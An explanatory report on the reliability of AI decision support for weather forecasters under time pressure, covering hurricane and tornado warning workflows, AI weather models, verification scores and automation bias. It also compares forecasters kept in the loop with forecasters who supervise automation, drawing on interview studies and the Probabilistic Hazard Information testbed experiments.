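# Reliability of AI decision support for weather forecasters and other experts under time pressure

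## How forecasters work in an emergency and where AI comes in

Weather forecasters combine their own judgement with guidance, which is any model or algorithm output they consult before issuing a forecast or warning. The official forecast is the one the weather service issues under its own authority. For decades the most important guidance has come from physics-based models, which compute future weather by solving equations of the atmosphere. In 2025 and 2026 several large weather services added AI weather models, which make predictions from relationships learned from past weather data. Other machine-learned tools now help forecasters decide on tornado warnings.

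Any of this guidance can be wrong, and someone or something has to catch the error before the public acts on it. To do this, a hurricane forecaster has about three hours between the start of a forecast cycle and publication, while a forecaster deciding on a tornado warning has a few minutes.

### The hurricane forecast

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of the US National Weather Service, makes a new forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a cycle starts at 0000, 0600, 1200 or 1800 UTC, and the NHC issues the forecast three hours later. Each forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead.

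The forecaster spends a good part of those three hours working out what the storm is doing now. *Advisory Preparation Exercise* (2023), a training exercise from a World Meteorological Organization workshop, walks through one cycle starting at 18:00 UTC. Estimates from satellites and a reconnaissance aircraft arrive in the first half hour. They differ on where the center is, and their wind speeds range from 35 to 40 knots. The forecaster settles on a position and an intensity and, at about 18:45, submits them to start the models. Guidance comes back at about 19:00, a coordination call with other Weather Service offices and the Defense Department follows at 20:00, and the deadline is 21:00.

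The forecaster has roughly an hour to turn the guidance into a track, an intensity forecast and a forecast of how far the winds extend. In the exercise, the guidance for 36 hours ahead ranges from 52 to 76 knots, which could mean a tropical storm or a hurricane (hurricane strength starts at 64 knots). At 19:34 the aircraft reports surface winds of 53 knots, well above every estimate the forecaster had when starting the models. With 26 minutes left before the call, the forecaster has to decide whether to revise the forecast and run the models again.

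Deadlines also limit which guidance forecasters can use. Forecasters call a model early if its output arrives during the forecast cycle and late if it does not. Cangialosi and colleagues give the example of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US physics-based global model. Its 1200 UTC run finishes at about 1600, an hour after the NHC publishes its forecast. The workaround is to take the previous run, from 0600, and shift it so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position and intensity at 1200. The result is called an "interpolated" model and counts as early. The procedure accepts runs up to 12 hours old, so a forecast published at 1500 may use a model run that started from atmospheric conditions at 0000.

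Forecasters rely on a consensus, which combines several models' forecasts, and rarely follow a single model. The combination sometimes uses weights or corrections based on each model's past errors. In a sample discussion from *National Weather Service Products*, a National Hurricane Center training course for users of the forecasts, nearly all the track models have shifted west since the last cycle, leaving the previous official track near the eastern edge of the model tracks. The forecaster therefore moves the new track west, close to the consensus.

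The NHC issues a hurricane warning 36 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, and a watch 48 hours before. That leaves time for several more forecast cycles before the storm arrives, and forecasters can issue a special advisory at any time if the storm changes unexpectedly. Forecasters who miss an error at one deadline therefore have a fair chance of correcting it at the next, although people may already have started to evacuate or decided not to.

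### The tornado warning

The National Weather Service issues tornado warnings from its 122 local forecast offices, where forecasters rely mainly on radar. Doppler radar measures whether air is moving toward or away from the antenna, so rotation shows up as a couplet, two neighboring patches of opposite motion. According to the Weather Service, when couplets appear at several heights in a storm and persist for ten minutes or more, a tornado is possible and a warning is imminent.

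The National Weather Service's *Warning Methodology* (2022) describes the four-step procedure taught to new warning forecasters. The forecaster screens all the storms in the area on a display of one-hour radar loops, ranks them by threat, analyzes the most threatening one, and decides. The ranking accounts for rotation, hail size, spotter reports, the people in the storm's path, and whether an existing warning is about to expire. One pass should take about five minutes, "with experience", and the forecaster then starts again with the next storm. The forecaster skips the analysis and warns at once if the top-ranked storm has a high-confidence signature or report and either has no adequate warning or has one with less than five minutes left.

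The National Weather Service course *Storm-Based Warning Fundamentals* divides issuing a warning into ten steps, including tracking the storm's motion, adjusting the polygon that marks the threatened area, choosing the wording and proofreading the text. Trainees should complete all ten in under two minutes. The course also lists mistakes caused by hurrying, such as entering an implausible storm speed or naming the wrong source. In most offices, a tornado warning lasts 30 minutes by default.

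Forecasters therefore have only the time they can spare from a five-minute pass to check an algorithm's output, often with several storms in progress. A tornado they miss may be over before their next pass.

### What the AI tools provide

AI and physics-based weather models both forecast from the current state of the atmosphere. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that a physics-based model solves the equations of the atmosphere, which takes an enormous supercomputer for every forecast. Developers of an AI model do the heavy computation beforehand, training it on a reanalysis, a global record that combines decades of observations, until it reproduces how pressure, wind, temperature and other variables change together.

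AICON, the German weather service's model, is a neural network. To make a forecast, it takes in the state of the atmosphere now and three hours ago and predicts the state three hours from now (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, *AICON*, 2026). It then feeds that prediction into the next step. A five-day forecast takes forty steps, and the model doesn't solve any equations of motion.

Forecasters mostly gain speed and variety from AI models. According to TechSpot, NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, says its AI version of the GFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based original. Such low computing needs make it practical to run large ensembles, which are sets of forecasts with slight variations that show the range of possible outcomes. However, even a fast model cannot run until the observations that define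 its starting point are available, so its forecasts are not necessarily early.

Hogsett also values AI models because their errors differ from those of physics-based models, which gives forecasters an independent view of the uncertainty. That independence is only partial, since AICON, for example, learned from data produced by the German weather service's own physics-based forecasting system and may share some of its biases.

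AI models are harder for forecasters to understand than physics-based ones. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that relying on AI models is a little uncomfortable because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. Nobody can read through the billions of calculations in a physics-based model either, but forecasters know which processes its equations represent and where those equations tend to fail.

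Other tools turn radar, satellite or model data into the probability of a particular hazard. They fill a gap because physics-based weather models do not explicitly predict severe weather such as tornadoes, as Clark and Potvin (2023) point out in *The Role of AI and machine-learning in the Hazardous Weather Testbed*. (A testbed is a facility where working forecasters try experimental tools on live or replayed weather.) Forecasters have had to rely on proxies instead. One example, from *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026), is updraft helicity, a measure of rotation in a modeled storm's rising air, which forecasters interpret with rules of thumb.

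The Tornado Probability algorithm (TORP) works at the shortest range. It feeds radar measurements of a storm into a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the probability that the storm will produce a tornado. CIWRO, the research institute at the University of Oklahoma that developed TORP, says forecasters use it to identify intensifying storms quickly. *A Benchmark Dataset for Tornado Detection and Prediction* (2024) presents a neural network that uses raw radar imagery instead, so nobody has to choose the measurements in advance.

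The Warn-on-Forecast System is meant for longer lead times (the time between a forecast or warning and the event). It combines radar, satellite and ground observations in a model of individual storms. The NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) credits it with tornado lead times of up to two hours, and it moved to the National Weather Service as a demonstration in 2025. A CIWRO product merges its output with TORP and another algorithm into one set of hazard probabilities that moves with the storms and updates every five minutes, about as often as a forecaster completes a pass.

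The newest AI tools for forecasters are assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They summarize, draft, answer questions or call other software for the forecaster. Both routines include such tasks. In the WMO exercise, the hurricane forecaster has only 30 to 45 minutes to write the advisory after the coordination call, and the warning forecaster must assemble and proofread text in seconds. Hogsett mentions that AI could help sift the vast amount of incoming data, but more as a possibility than as current practice.

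### When AI models entered operations

Weather services around the world use forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental center that adopted AI forecasting early. ECMWF began running its AI model operationally alongside its physics-based one on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). On 1 July it added an ensemble version that produces 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025).

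Cangialosi and colleagues call the 2025 hurricane season the first in which the NHC brought AI-based models into real-time operations, though many were still under development and some did not arrive reliably enough for routine use. Hogsett describes the season as one of experimentation, in which forecasters began to use the new models as guidance once they had some experience with them. The most prominent was a hurricane model that Google DeepMind developed in partnership with the NHC. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September 2026 its track forecasts for the season were more accurate than the official ones.

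NOAA has since deployed an AI version of the GFS, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid ensemble combining AI and physics-based forecasts. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) dates the launch to 17 December 2025. In Germany, AICON began technical operation in September 2025 and full operational use on 2 March 2026. These deployments are so recent that no weather service has more than two hurricane seasons of operational experience with such models.

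### How meteorologists score forecasts and warnings

For events that either happen or do not, the scores are calculated from three counts. Suppose an office records 40 hits (a warning, then a tornado), 10 misses (a tornado without a warning) and 60 false alarms (a warning without a tornado).

- Probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning: 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.80.
- False alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed: 60 / (40 + 60) = 0.60.
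- Critical success index is hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together: 40 / (40 + 10 + 60) = 0.36.

None of these measures counts the many harmless storms for which the office rightly issued no warning, because they would dominate the score. Improving one measure can also worsen another. If the same office required stronger evidence before warning, it might have 30 hits, 20 misses and 30 false alarms. The false alarm ratio would improve to 0.50 and the critical success index would rise slightly to 0.38, but twice as many tornadoes would strike without a warning. Whether the office would be better overall depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which no score can determine.

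Forecasters at the US National Weather Service may have raised their threshold for warning after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that the service met its false alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years after 2011 but missed its detection and lead time goals in all 12. They could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting this change in threshold. The goals were detection of at least 72%, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes, and a false alarm ratio no higher than 71%, which gives a sense of how hard the problem is.

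Official figures need careful interpretation because the service divides each tornado's track into one-minute segments and averages over them. Bewley and colleagues describe a 2022 tornado near Dallas that lasted 16 minutes. The warning came 7 minutes after touchdown, so people in the first part of its path had no notice, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes because later segments did get advance warning.

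Probabilities are also judged by their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events occur. If TORP gives each of a hundred storms a 30% probability, about thirty of them should produce tornadoes. Even with calibrated probabilities, forecasters must still decide how high the probability should be before they issue a warning. A project at NWC REU (2025), a student research program in Oklahoma, suggested a TORP value of 30–40% as a guide for forecasters, but any such cut-off involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

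For quantities such as a hurricane's position, forecasters measure the error directly and then convert it into skill, the percentage by which the error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the error of the forecast and $e_b$ is the error of the baseline. Dividing by $e_b$ adjusts for how easy the storms were to predict. For hurricane tracks, the NHC's baseline is a statistical model that extrapolates from the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms, without using information about the current atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official 12-hour track forecasts had a mean error of 20 nautical miles and a skill of 52%, which implies a baseline error of about 42 nautical miles.

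### How reliance goes wrong

Those scores rate a tool or an official forecast. They do not measure how a forecaster used the tool, which can go wrong in more than one way. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, where a person acts on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert.

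CIWRO notes that wind turbines, birds and insects contaminate radar images, and one testbed forecaster quoted by Clark and Potvin wanted better filters for detections that were not weather. If such an echo set off a high tornado probability, a forecaster who issued a warning without looking at the underlying radar data would be making a commission error. An omission error could occur if a forecaster were busy with three storms that TORP had flagged and nobody looked at a fourth, unflagged storm in which a couplet was tightening.

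Under-reliance is the opposite failure: rejecting or ignoring automated advice that is right. It could have happened with Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Meszaros reports that conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model forecast from the start that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. A forecaster who rejected the AI track because it disagreed with everything else would have lost the best guidance available.

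A bad outcome does not prove any of these, because a forecaster may check the guidance carefully, find nothing wrong, and still issue a bad forecast if the available data could not have revealed the problem. Remedies also involve trade-offs, since urging forecasters to distrust a tool more will probably lead them to reject some of its correct advice.

People who work on these systems disagree about how to protect against such errors. Hogsett and others want experts to stay in the loop, making or adjusting every forecast before it goes out and using AI output only as advice. Others want the forecaster over the loop, with automation issuing forecasts and a person stepping in only when needed. A third group doubts that people under time pressure catch enough errors to be the main safeguard in either arrangement, and would rely mainly on testing the tools and limiting what they may do.

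## The view that forecasters should decide and AI should advise

Hogsett answered "a resounding 'no'" when the National Weather Service asked whether AI would eventually replace the human hurricane forecaster. Hogsett said that new tools are arriving faster than ever and none of them is perfect, so the National Hurricane Center needs "trusted experts in the loop" to make sense of them. Hogsett believes that without those experts, "lives and property would be at greater risk".

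The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, takes the same position. Its *AI in weather science* says meteorologists will keep "a vital role in validating and issuing forecasts". Steve Ramsdale, a senior operational meteorologist there, wants machine learning to recommend which times, places or tools deserve a forecaster's attention, while the forecaster makes the final decision (*Towards a Future Forecast Process*, 2024).

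NHC staff regularly send Google DeepMind feedback on its hurricane model, and the Met Office is developing an AI weather model called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute. Both weather agencies still want the forecaster to make the final decision, for four main reasons.

### Why they want a person to decide

The first argument for this view is that physics-based and AI models go wrong in different ways, so a forecaster who knows how each tends to err can judge which to trust in a given storm. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that "every storm has different forecast challenges", which is why the center blends the best models. For example, Google DeepMind's model had the best track forecast for Hurricane Isaias, but the NHC's blended forecast was more accurate about the storm's strength.

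This doesn't quite establish the need for a forecaster, because a formula can blend models into a consensus. The forecaster has to know something the formula leaves out, which does happen. In the WMO training exercise, only someone following the observations could have known that the aircraft's late wind report had made the guidance outdated.

Forecasters also have to turn their forecasts into information people can act on. A town cannot work out from a hurricane's track and maximum wind speed alone whether to expect flooding. Brennan describes the forecaster's job as translating the hurricane forecast "into the hazard space", which is what the public needs to pay attention to. Ramsdale says similarly that the Met Office's customers increasingly want to know how the weather will affect them. Answering that requires information about population, land use and the timing of public events as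 well as the weather. In the Met Office's *How will AI weather forecasts make maximum impacts for users?*, Ramsdale says the organization's ability to "empower decision-makers" will become more important as forecasts and products change.

Someone must also answer for the decision. At the National Weather Service, forecasters have sole authority to issue watches and warnings, so a named office and a person on shift are responsible for each one. Hogsett and Ramsdale discuss trust more than responsibility, but the two are connected, because a forecaster can explain to an emergency manager why a warning went out and can be questioned afterwards if it was wrong. The public seems wary of AI forecasts. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (2026) reports that 11% of people were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, against 30% for established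 methods. This is fairly weak support for keeping the decision with forecasters, since the figures compare forecasting methods and do not show whether a forecaster's approval would make people more confident in an AI forecast.

Finally, users need forecasts that don't swing back and forth every six hours. Brennan says that models can change drastically between updates and that human forecasters provide "continuity". Suppose new guidance moves a hurricane's landfall 60 miles west and the forecaster moves the official track only 30. If the next run shifts back, the forecaster has spared people a false alarm, but if the new guidance was right, the official forecast stays 30 miles off for another six hours. The forecaster has to guess whether the shift is real when setting the track.

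### What a tool must show first

Forecasters can weigh a tool's advice only if they know how it behaves. Hogsett says the NHC and its partners verify and test AI tools before using them for operational decisions. During a period of experimentation, forecasters then learn how a model performs "in a variety of situations", including where it is weak. The NHC spent 2024 and 2025 mainly on this experimentation.

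One good forecast is not enough to show that an AI model is reliable. Hogsett says that AI models identified the likely track and intensity of 2025's Hurricane Melissa very early, but that traditional models did better in other cases and that judging a new model takes a long time.

The German weather service ran a similar trial before adopting AICON. According to Göcke and colleagues, its forecasters compared AICON with other models almost daily, mainly for forecasts up to three days ahead over Germany and central Europe. They considered its precipitation forecasts as good as those of ICON, the service's physics-based model. They also noticed that it underestimated the heaviest precipitation in a few extreme situations, as did the other models. Forecasters need to know about tendencies like this. But they recorded only their impressions, without measurements, so it is hard to tell how accurate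 those impressions were.

Good average scores are not enough for forecasters either. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that forecasters also value physically plausible output and recognizable weather patterns, so it includes case studies as well as scores. In the user studies reported in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), people wanted to see a model's performance in different rainfall scenarios, its reasoning and its confidence.

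AI models may change too quickly for forecasters to build up this kind of familiarity. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who formerly advised the NHC, told Meszaros that developers update AI models within months or even weeks, whereas traditional models get an update once a year at best. A forecaster who spends a season learning that a model turns storms north too early may find that the next version doesn't, or that it has a new fault. Hogsett acknowledges that the speed of change is one of AI's disadvantages. The view that forecasters should decide would be easier to defend if each update came with a rerun of past storms, so that forecasters could see how the model's errors had changed.

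### What forecasters told interviewers

Researchers asked National Weather Service forecasters about AI in two interview studies. In the larger, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. They randomly selected offices in areas prone to severe storms or coastal fog, then randomly chose which type of position to interview at each. Each forecaster reviewed a prototype tool. For 12 of them, the interviewers called it "new guidance" and revealed only at the end that it was AI.

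None of the 12 thought less of the tool after learning this, and some became more interested. Nobody in the full group of 29 opposed using AI in forecasting, but Wirz and colleagues caution that skeptics may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. Forecasters hoped for more accurate guidance and faster model runs, but worried that AI would miss rare events, that its forecasts would change sharply from one run to the next, and that it would replace them. One forecaster's biggest fear was that colleagues would come to trust a tool and then use it in conditions outside its training data.

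Some also misunderstood the technology. Several expected AI tools to keep learning from their mistakes after deployment, although developers generally retrain models only occasionally. Another believed that AI guidance was free of human bias. These misunderstandings matter for the advisory view because a forecaster who expects a tool to correct itself has less reason to watch for recurring errors.

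Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, looked more closely at how trust develops. Their 16 forecasters are the severe-weather group from the larger study, so the two sets of results are not independent. Seven reviewed a random forest that predicts the probability of severe hail. The other nine reviewed a neural network that predicts storm type, which helps forecasters anticipate a storm's hazards. Both tools forecast up to 36 hours ahead, and none of the forecasters had seen them before.

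The forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 after reading a short introduction. They then read descriptions of six of its features, thinking aloud and sorting each by whether it raised or lowered their trust, and rated the tool again.

| Information about the tool | Raised trust | No effect | Lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification scores | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
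| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use with a different physics-based model from the one used in training (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The initial ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Nearly everything the forecasters read made them more trusting, which is a little worrying because the tools' developers had supplied the material and the forecasters had not yet used either tool in live weather. The ratings show what persuades forecasters but not whether the tools deserved the extra trust.

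One forecaster raised a rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Another said that using new guidance once or twice would not be enough: "it's got to be multiple cases". Cains and colleagues describe trust as developing in three overlapping phases. Forecasters first check whether the tool's output fits their understanding of the atmosphere. They then study it outside their forecasting duties, looking at past cases and at when and why it fails. Finally, they watch it in live weather and may begin to use it. Over time, experienced forecasters build what one of them called a "catalog or library in their mind" of which models do well in which situations.

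Most learning about an AI tool has to happen before an emergency. Forecasters said they had too much information and had to "pick and choose" during fast-moving events. One wanted to learn in preseason training how the storm-type probabilities were derived, and did not expect to look it up on the day of a severe storm.

Both studies predate the AI weather models now in use. The interviews ended in July 2023, about a year and a half before ECMWF made its AI model operational, and the forecasters reviewed prototypes for single hazards. A later study, *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026), draws on 18 interviews with US meteorologists and others in the weather business. Most were researchers, managers or senior staff at private companies, and only one headed a National Weather Service office, so the study offers little evidence about forecasters on shift. Its participants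 judged AI by familiar standards. The head meteorologist of one private company wanted "an underwriter's lab for AI evaluation", meaning an independent body to test the models, and wanted the same for new satellite instruments.

### What the view assumes

The argument depends on forecasters recognizing bad guidance in time. Cains and colleagues' interviews with forecasters did not test this, but they give some reasons for doubt. One forecaster said that knowing how a tool derives its output would save time, because "I don't need to check all the other parameters". Another cared about a model's inner workings at first, but much less "once I trust" it. Both are sensible ways to cope with a heavy workload, but trust earned over many good forecasts could reduce the checking meant to catch a bad one. Cains and colleagues recommend comparing what forecasters say with what they do in live operations.

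Forecasters' impressions of a model can also differ from its measured accuracy. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a 2024 testbed experiment, led by Maria Madsen, in which forecasters and researchers rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and the physics-based GFS. Participants rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the leading AI model, best on 4. They preferred the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures, probably because its maps showed more realistic detail. The experiment used older AI models, and no one had to issue a warning, so it doesn't show how forecasters would act in an emergency. Still, a realistic-looking map can be wrong, and a forecaster who judges by appearance may reject the better forecast.

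Ramsdale notes that forecasters under pressure who have too much data may fall back on familiar sources, which are not necessarily the most valuable ones. Ramsdale proposes using machine learning to point them to the hazards that need attention, and researchers at the Met Office are using an archive of past severe weather warnings for this. This would save time, but it would also give the AI more influence than the word "advice" suggests. If the system failed to highlight a dangerous storm, a busy forecaster might never examine it, which would be an omission error even though a person still made every final decision. A system trained on past warnings might also learn to overlook the kinds of storms that forecasters used to overlook.

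The other assumption is that forecasters' changes improve the forecast. A forecaster who spots a fault in the guidance can still correct it by too much or in the wrong direction. Hogsett says that across many storms the official forecast has been more skillful than any individual model. The 2026 season's track forecasts are an exception, since Google DeepMind's model was ahead by September.

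## The view that automation should issue forecasts and people should supervise

By 2018, automated forecasts of everyday weather matched or beat the ones that National Weather Service forecasters edited by hand. In *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (2018), the Seattle atmospheric scientist Cliff Mass compared forecasts of temperature and precipitation one to three days ahead for Denver, Seattle and Washington, DC. The service ranked below fourth in all three cities, and the companies ahead of it had automated nearly all their forecasts. By the service's own figures, an automated blend of models predicted temperature at least as well as its forecasters up to seven days ahead. Mass wants automation to do most daily forecasting, with forecasters supervising it and stepping in on the rare occasions when it fails.

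### Why they want automation to go first

A forecast gets older while someone edits it. Rose, Eck and colleagues (2015) report in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* that human editing at the company, a private forecasting business, added at least two hours between a model run and publication. In summer 2014 the company eliminated the time allowed for checking before publication. Its forecasters now draw an area on a map and attach a correction, such as a limit on snowfall, which the system applies whenever a customer requests a forecast for that area. One forecaster said that the time needed to finish the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country had fallen from up to two hours to about 30 minutes. By 2020 the company was updating forecasts for more than 2 billion locations at least hourly, and Lidrbauch (2020), in *Humans over the Forecast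 Loop at The Weather Company, an IBM Business*, calls it impractical to make those updates wait for people.

Editing doesn't reliably improve the forecast either. In *Trends in the Evolving Role of the Forecaster*, David Novak of the National Weather Service describes the evidence on human edits as "decidedly mixed," with results that depend on the weather variable, the lead time and how unusual the conditions are. For floods, *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* found official US forecasts more accurate than a machine-learning model for the first 12 to 18 hours and less accurate after that, although in a California-Nevada comparison the forecasters were more accurate up to 96 hours ahead.

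Mass's third complaint is that forecasters waste hours perfecting one version of the next seven days, when modern guidance consists of many versions that nobody could edit individually. Mass would rather they concentrated on the next few hours, on extreme weather and on helping local agencies prepare. One example is the October 2017 disaster in California's wine country, which killed 44 people. Mass considers the weather behind it highly predictable and believes better communication could have prevented the deaths.

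Forecasters are also in short supply. *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026) reports that in June the service still had over 300 fewer employees than at the start of 2025, after hiring about 274. Many of those who left had decades of experience, and *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (CBS News, 2026) describes the recruits as entry-level. The shortage makes routine editing harder to staff, but the loss of experience also weakens the case for supervision, because spotting a failing model takes experience.

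Many poorer countries have never had enough forecasters or computers. In *AI isn't built for the black swan era of bad weather*, Mukunda (2026) argues that AI models can give them accurate forecasts without the supercomputers and trained workforce that older methods required. Where nobody is available to edit forecasts, people may get no local warning unless it is automated.

Mukunda and the Oxford physicist Shruti Nath both have reservations, however. In *More extreme weather is coming* (2026), Nath notes that Africa contributes little of the data used to train AI models and that these models tend to underestimate record-breaking extremes. Nath wants AI to be "an information broker rather than an autonomous pilot", and her group is working with AfriClimate AI, an African research initiative, to adapt global models to local observations. The reach argument is therefore strongest for the countries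 where supervisors are hardest to find and the models most need supervision.

### In the loop and over the loop

Most flood forecasting systems still keep forecasters "in the loop", where they help produce the forecasts, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. If forecasters moved "over the loop", automation would issue the forecasts and they would supervise it.

Suppose a river model finishes a run for 200 towns at 6:00 and underestimates the flood in one of them because a rain gauge upstream has jammed. A forecaster in the loop reviews the run, sees heavy rain on radar where the gauge reports none, raises the forecast for that town and publishes all 200 at 8:00. If the forecaster is over the loop instead, the system publishes all 200 at 6:00, and the forecaster finds the error at 6:30 and corrects it. Every town gets a forecast two hours earlier, but one has a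 falsely reassuring forecast for half an hour, or for much longer if the forecaster doesn't notice the error.

Pagano, Pappenberger and colleagues write in *Automation and human expertise in operational river forecasting* that river forecasting agencies find automation attractive because their products are growing more complex while resources are tight. *The OverTheLoop Streamflow Forecast Demonstration Project*, from the US research consortium UCAR, adds that many promising datasets and methods are incompatible with the in-the-loop approach. UCAR uses the terms loosely, though. It says weather forecasting went over the loop three decades ago, when forecasters began interpreting model output instead of analyzing maps by hand. In the usual sense, a hurricane forecaster who sets every official track is still in the loop.

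### The Probabilistic Hazard Information experiments

The most developed trial of shared control over warnings took place at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Oklahoma. *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four annual rounds of the Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI) experiments, from 2014 to 2017. Twenty-seven forecasters took part, three of them twice, working on live storms and on past storms replayed as if live. From 2015, emergency managers used their forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens, and broadcasters joined in 2016.

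Forecasters maintained "objects" instead of issuing fixed warning polygons. An object is an outline around a storm's dangerous area that moves with the storm and carries a probability, a projected path and a written discussion. For hail and wind, software could create the objects automatically using ProbSevere, a model that uses radar, satellite and weather-model data to estimate how likely a storm is to become severe. The software updated these objects about every two minutes.

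After the 2015 round, the researchers defined four levels of automation:

| Level | Who controls the outline | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual forecast | Forecaster | Creates the object and sets everything in it |
| 2. Forecaster geometry | Forecaster | Redraws or moves the outline, and can leave motion, probability or text to the software |
| 3. Automated geometry | Software | Lets the software follow the storm, and can override the probability, text or other details |
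| 4. Automated forecast | Software | Watches without intervening |

The accounts differ on whether forecasters could change a storm's motion at level 3. Karstens and colleagues list motion among what forecasters could override, but James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, say that in 2016 the software controlled both motion and duration.

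Even at level 4, the software did not issue warnings automatically. From 2016, it labeled each of its severe-storm objects an advisory, and only a forecaster could upgrade an advisory to a warning. The experiments therefore tested over-the-loop tracking of storms but did not test automated warning decisions.

Forecasters' use of the automation varied greatly from year to year. Where automation was available, they produced about 60% of forecasts manually in 2015, but in 2016 they produced more than 80% at level 3. Level 3 remained the most common choice in 2017. ProbSevere had changed little, so Karstens and colleagues attribute the variation to changes in the software's controls.

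Forecasters trusted the software more to follow a storm than to judge its danger. When they worked with automated objects, they changed the outline only 10–20% of the time and the speed or direction 40–50% of the time. They kept the software's initial probability in about 5% of forecasts in 2016 and about 30% in 2017, after developers added predictions of how the probability would change over time. They intervened much more often than the supervisors Mass describes, who would step in only rarely.

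### Workload and speed

James and colleagues measured workload in the 2016 round by asking nine forecasters to complete a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100. The average was 58 for tornadoes, which had no automated objects, and 47 for lightning and 44 for severe thunderstorms, which did. Tornadoes are also more dangerous and need closer watching, so automation may not account for the difference. In a replayed case with scattered, short-lived storms and little tornado threat, the tornado score was only 40, while severe thunderstorms scored 48. The automation often tracked storms of that kind poorly, and forecasters had to take over.

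The automation did help forecasters handle the number of storms. They said they could comfortably manage four or five objects at once, but they worked on an average of 14.5 over the full length of a lightning case, and the software maintained others that they never touched. Forecasters used the software's probabilities to decide which storms to examine first.

Whether automation made individual forecasts faster is less clear. In 2014 forecasters could create or update one in 30 seconds to two minutes. Times were about a minute longer in 2016, which Karstens and colleagues attribute to awkward controls and extra tasks. Times fell again in 2017 after developers had dealt with both. In James and colleagues' recordings of the 2016 replays, forecasters worked for an average of 163 seconds on each severe-thunderstorm update and about 303 seconds on each tornado update. They updated severe-thunderstorm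 objects every 5.5 minutes on average and tornado objects about every 13 minutes.

Forecasters saved time mainly by not having to redraw outlines. According to Karstens and colleagues, those who left this to the software could spend longer studying radar or writing. The written discussion mattered most to the six emergency managers surveyed in 2017, who all rated its importance 10 out of 10. They ranked the storm's arrival time second, and that time is accurate only if a forecaster or the software keeps the outline up to date.

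### Where forecasters took control back

Forecasters took over from the software most completely for tornadoes. In 2015 the software created tornado objects for too many patches of rotation, so forecasters deleted them, started again and recommended keeping tornado objects manual. Tornado objects were still manual in 2017, when forecasters predicted tornado formation more accurately than duration, as Gillespie, LaDue and Karstens found in *Tornado Warning Decision Making with the Probabilistic Hazard Information Tool*. One forecaster updated a single object 16 times, but another updated less often when other storms needed attention.

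Forecasters also stepped in when tracking failed. When storms merged or split, the software could lose an object or replace it with a new one. Early in the 2016 round it did this without notice, so a forecaster might return to a storm and find that an object they had edited had disappeared along with its history. During the round, developers changed the software to show proposed mergers and splits in blue and let forecasters accept or block them.

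Being able to hand control back to the software was just as important. In 2016, a forecaster who overrode part of an automated object had to maintain that part until the object ended, which made forecasters reluctant to make corrections. The 2017 version let them do so. Karstens and colleagues concluded that forecasters should be able to move between levels of automation as a storm changes, leaving weak storms to the software and taking full control of the most dangerous ones.

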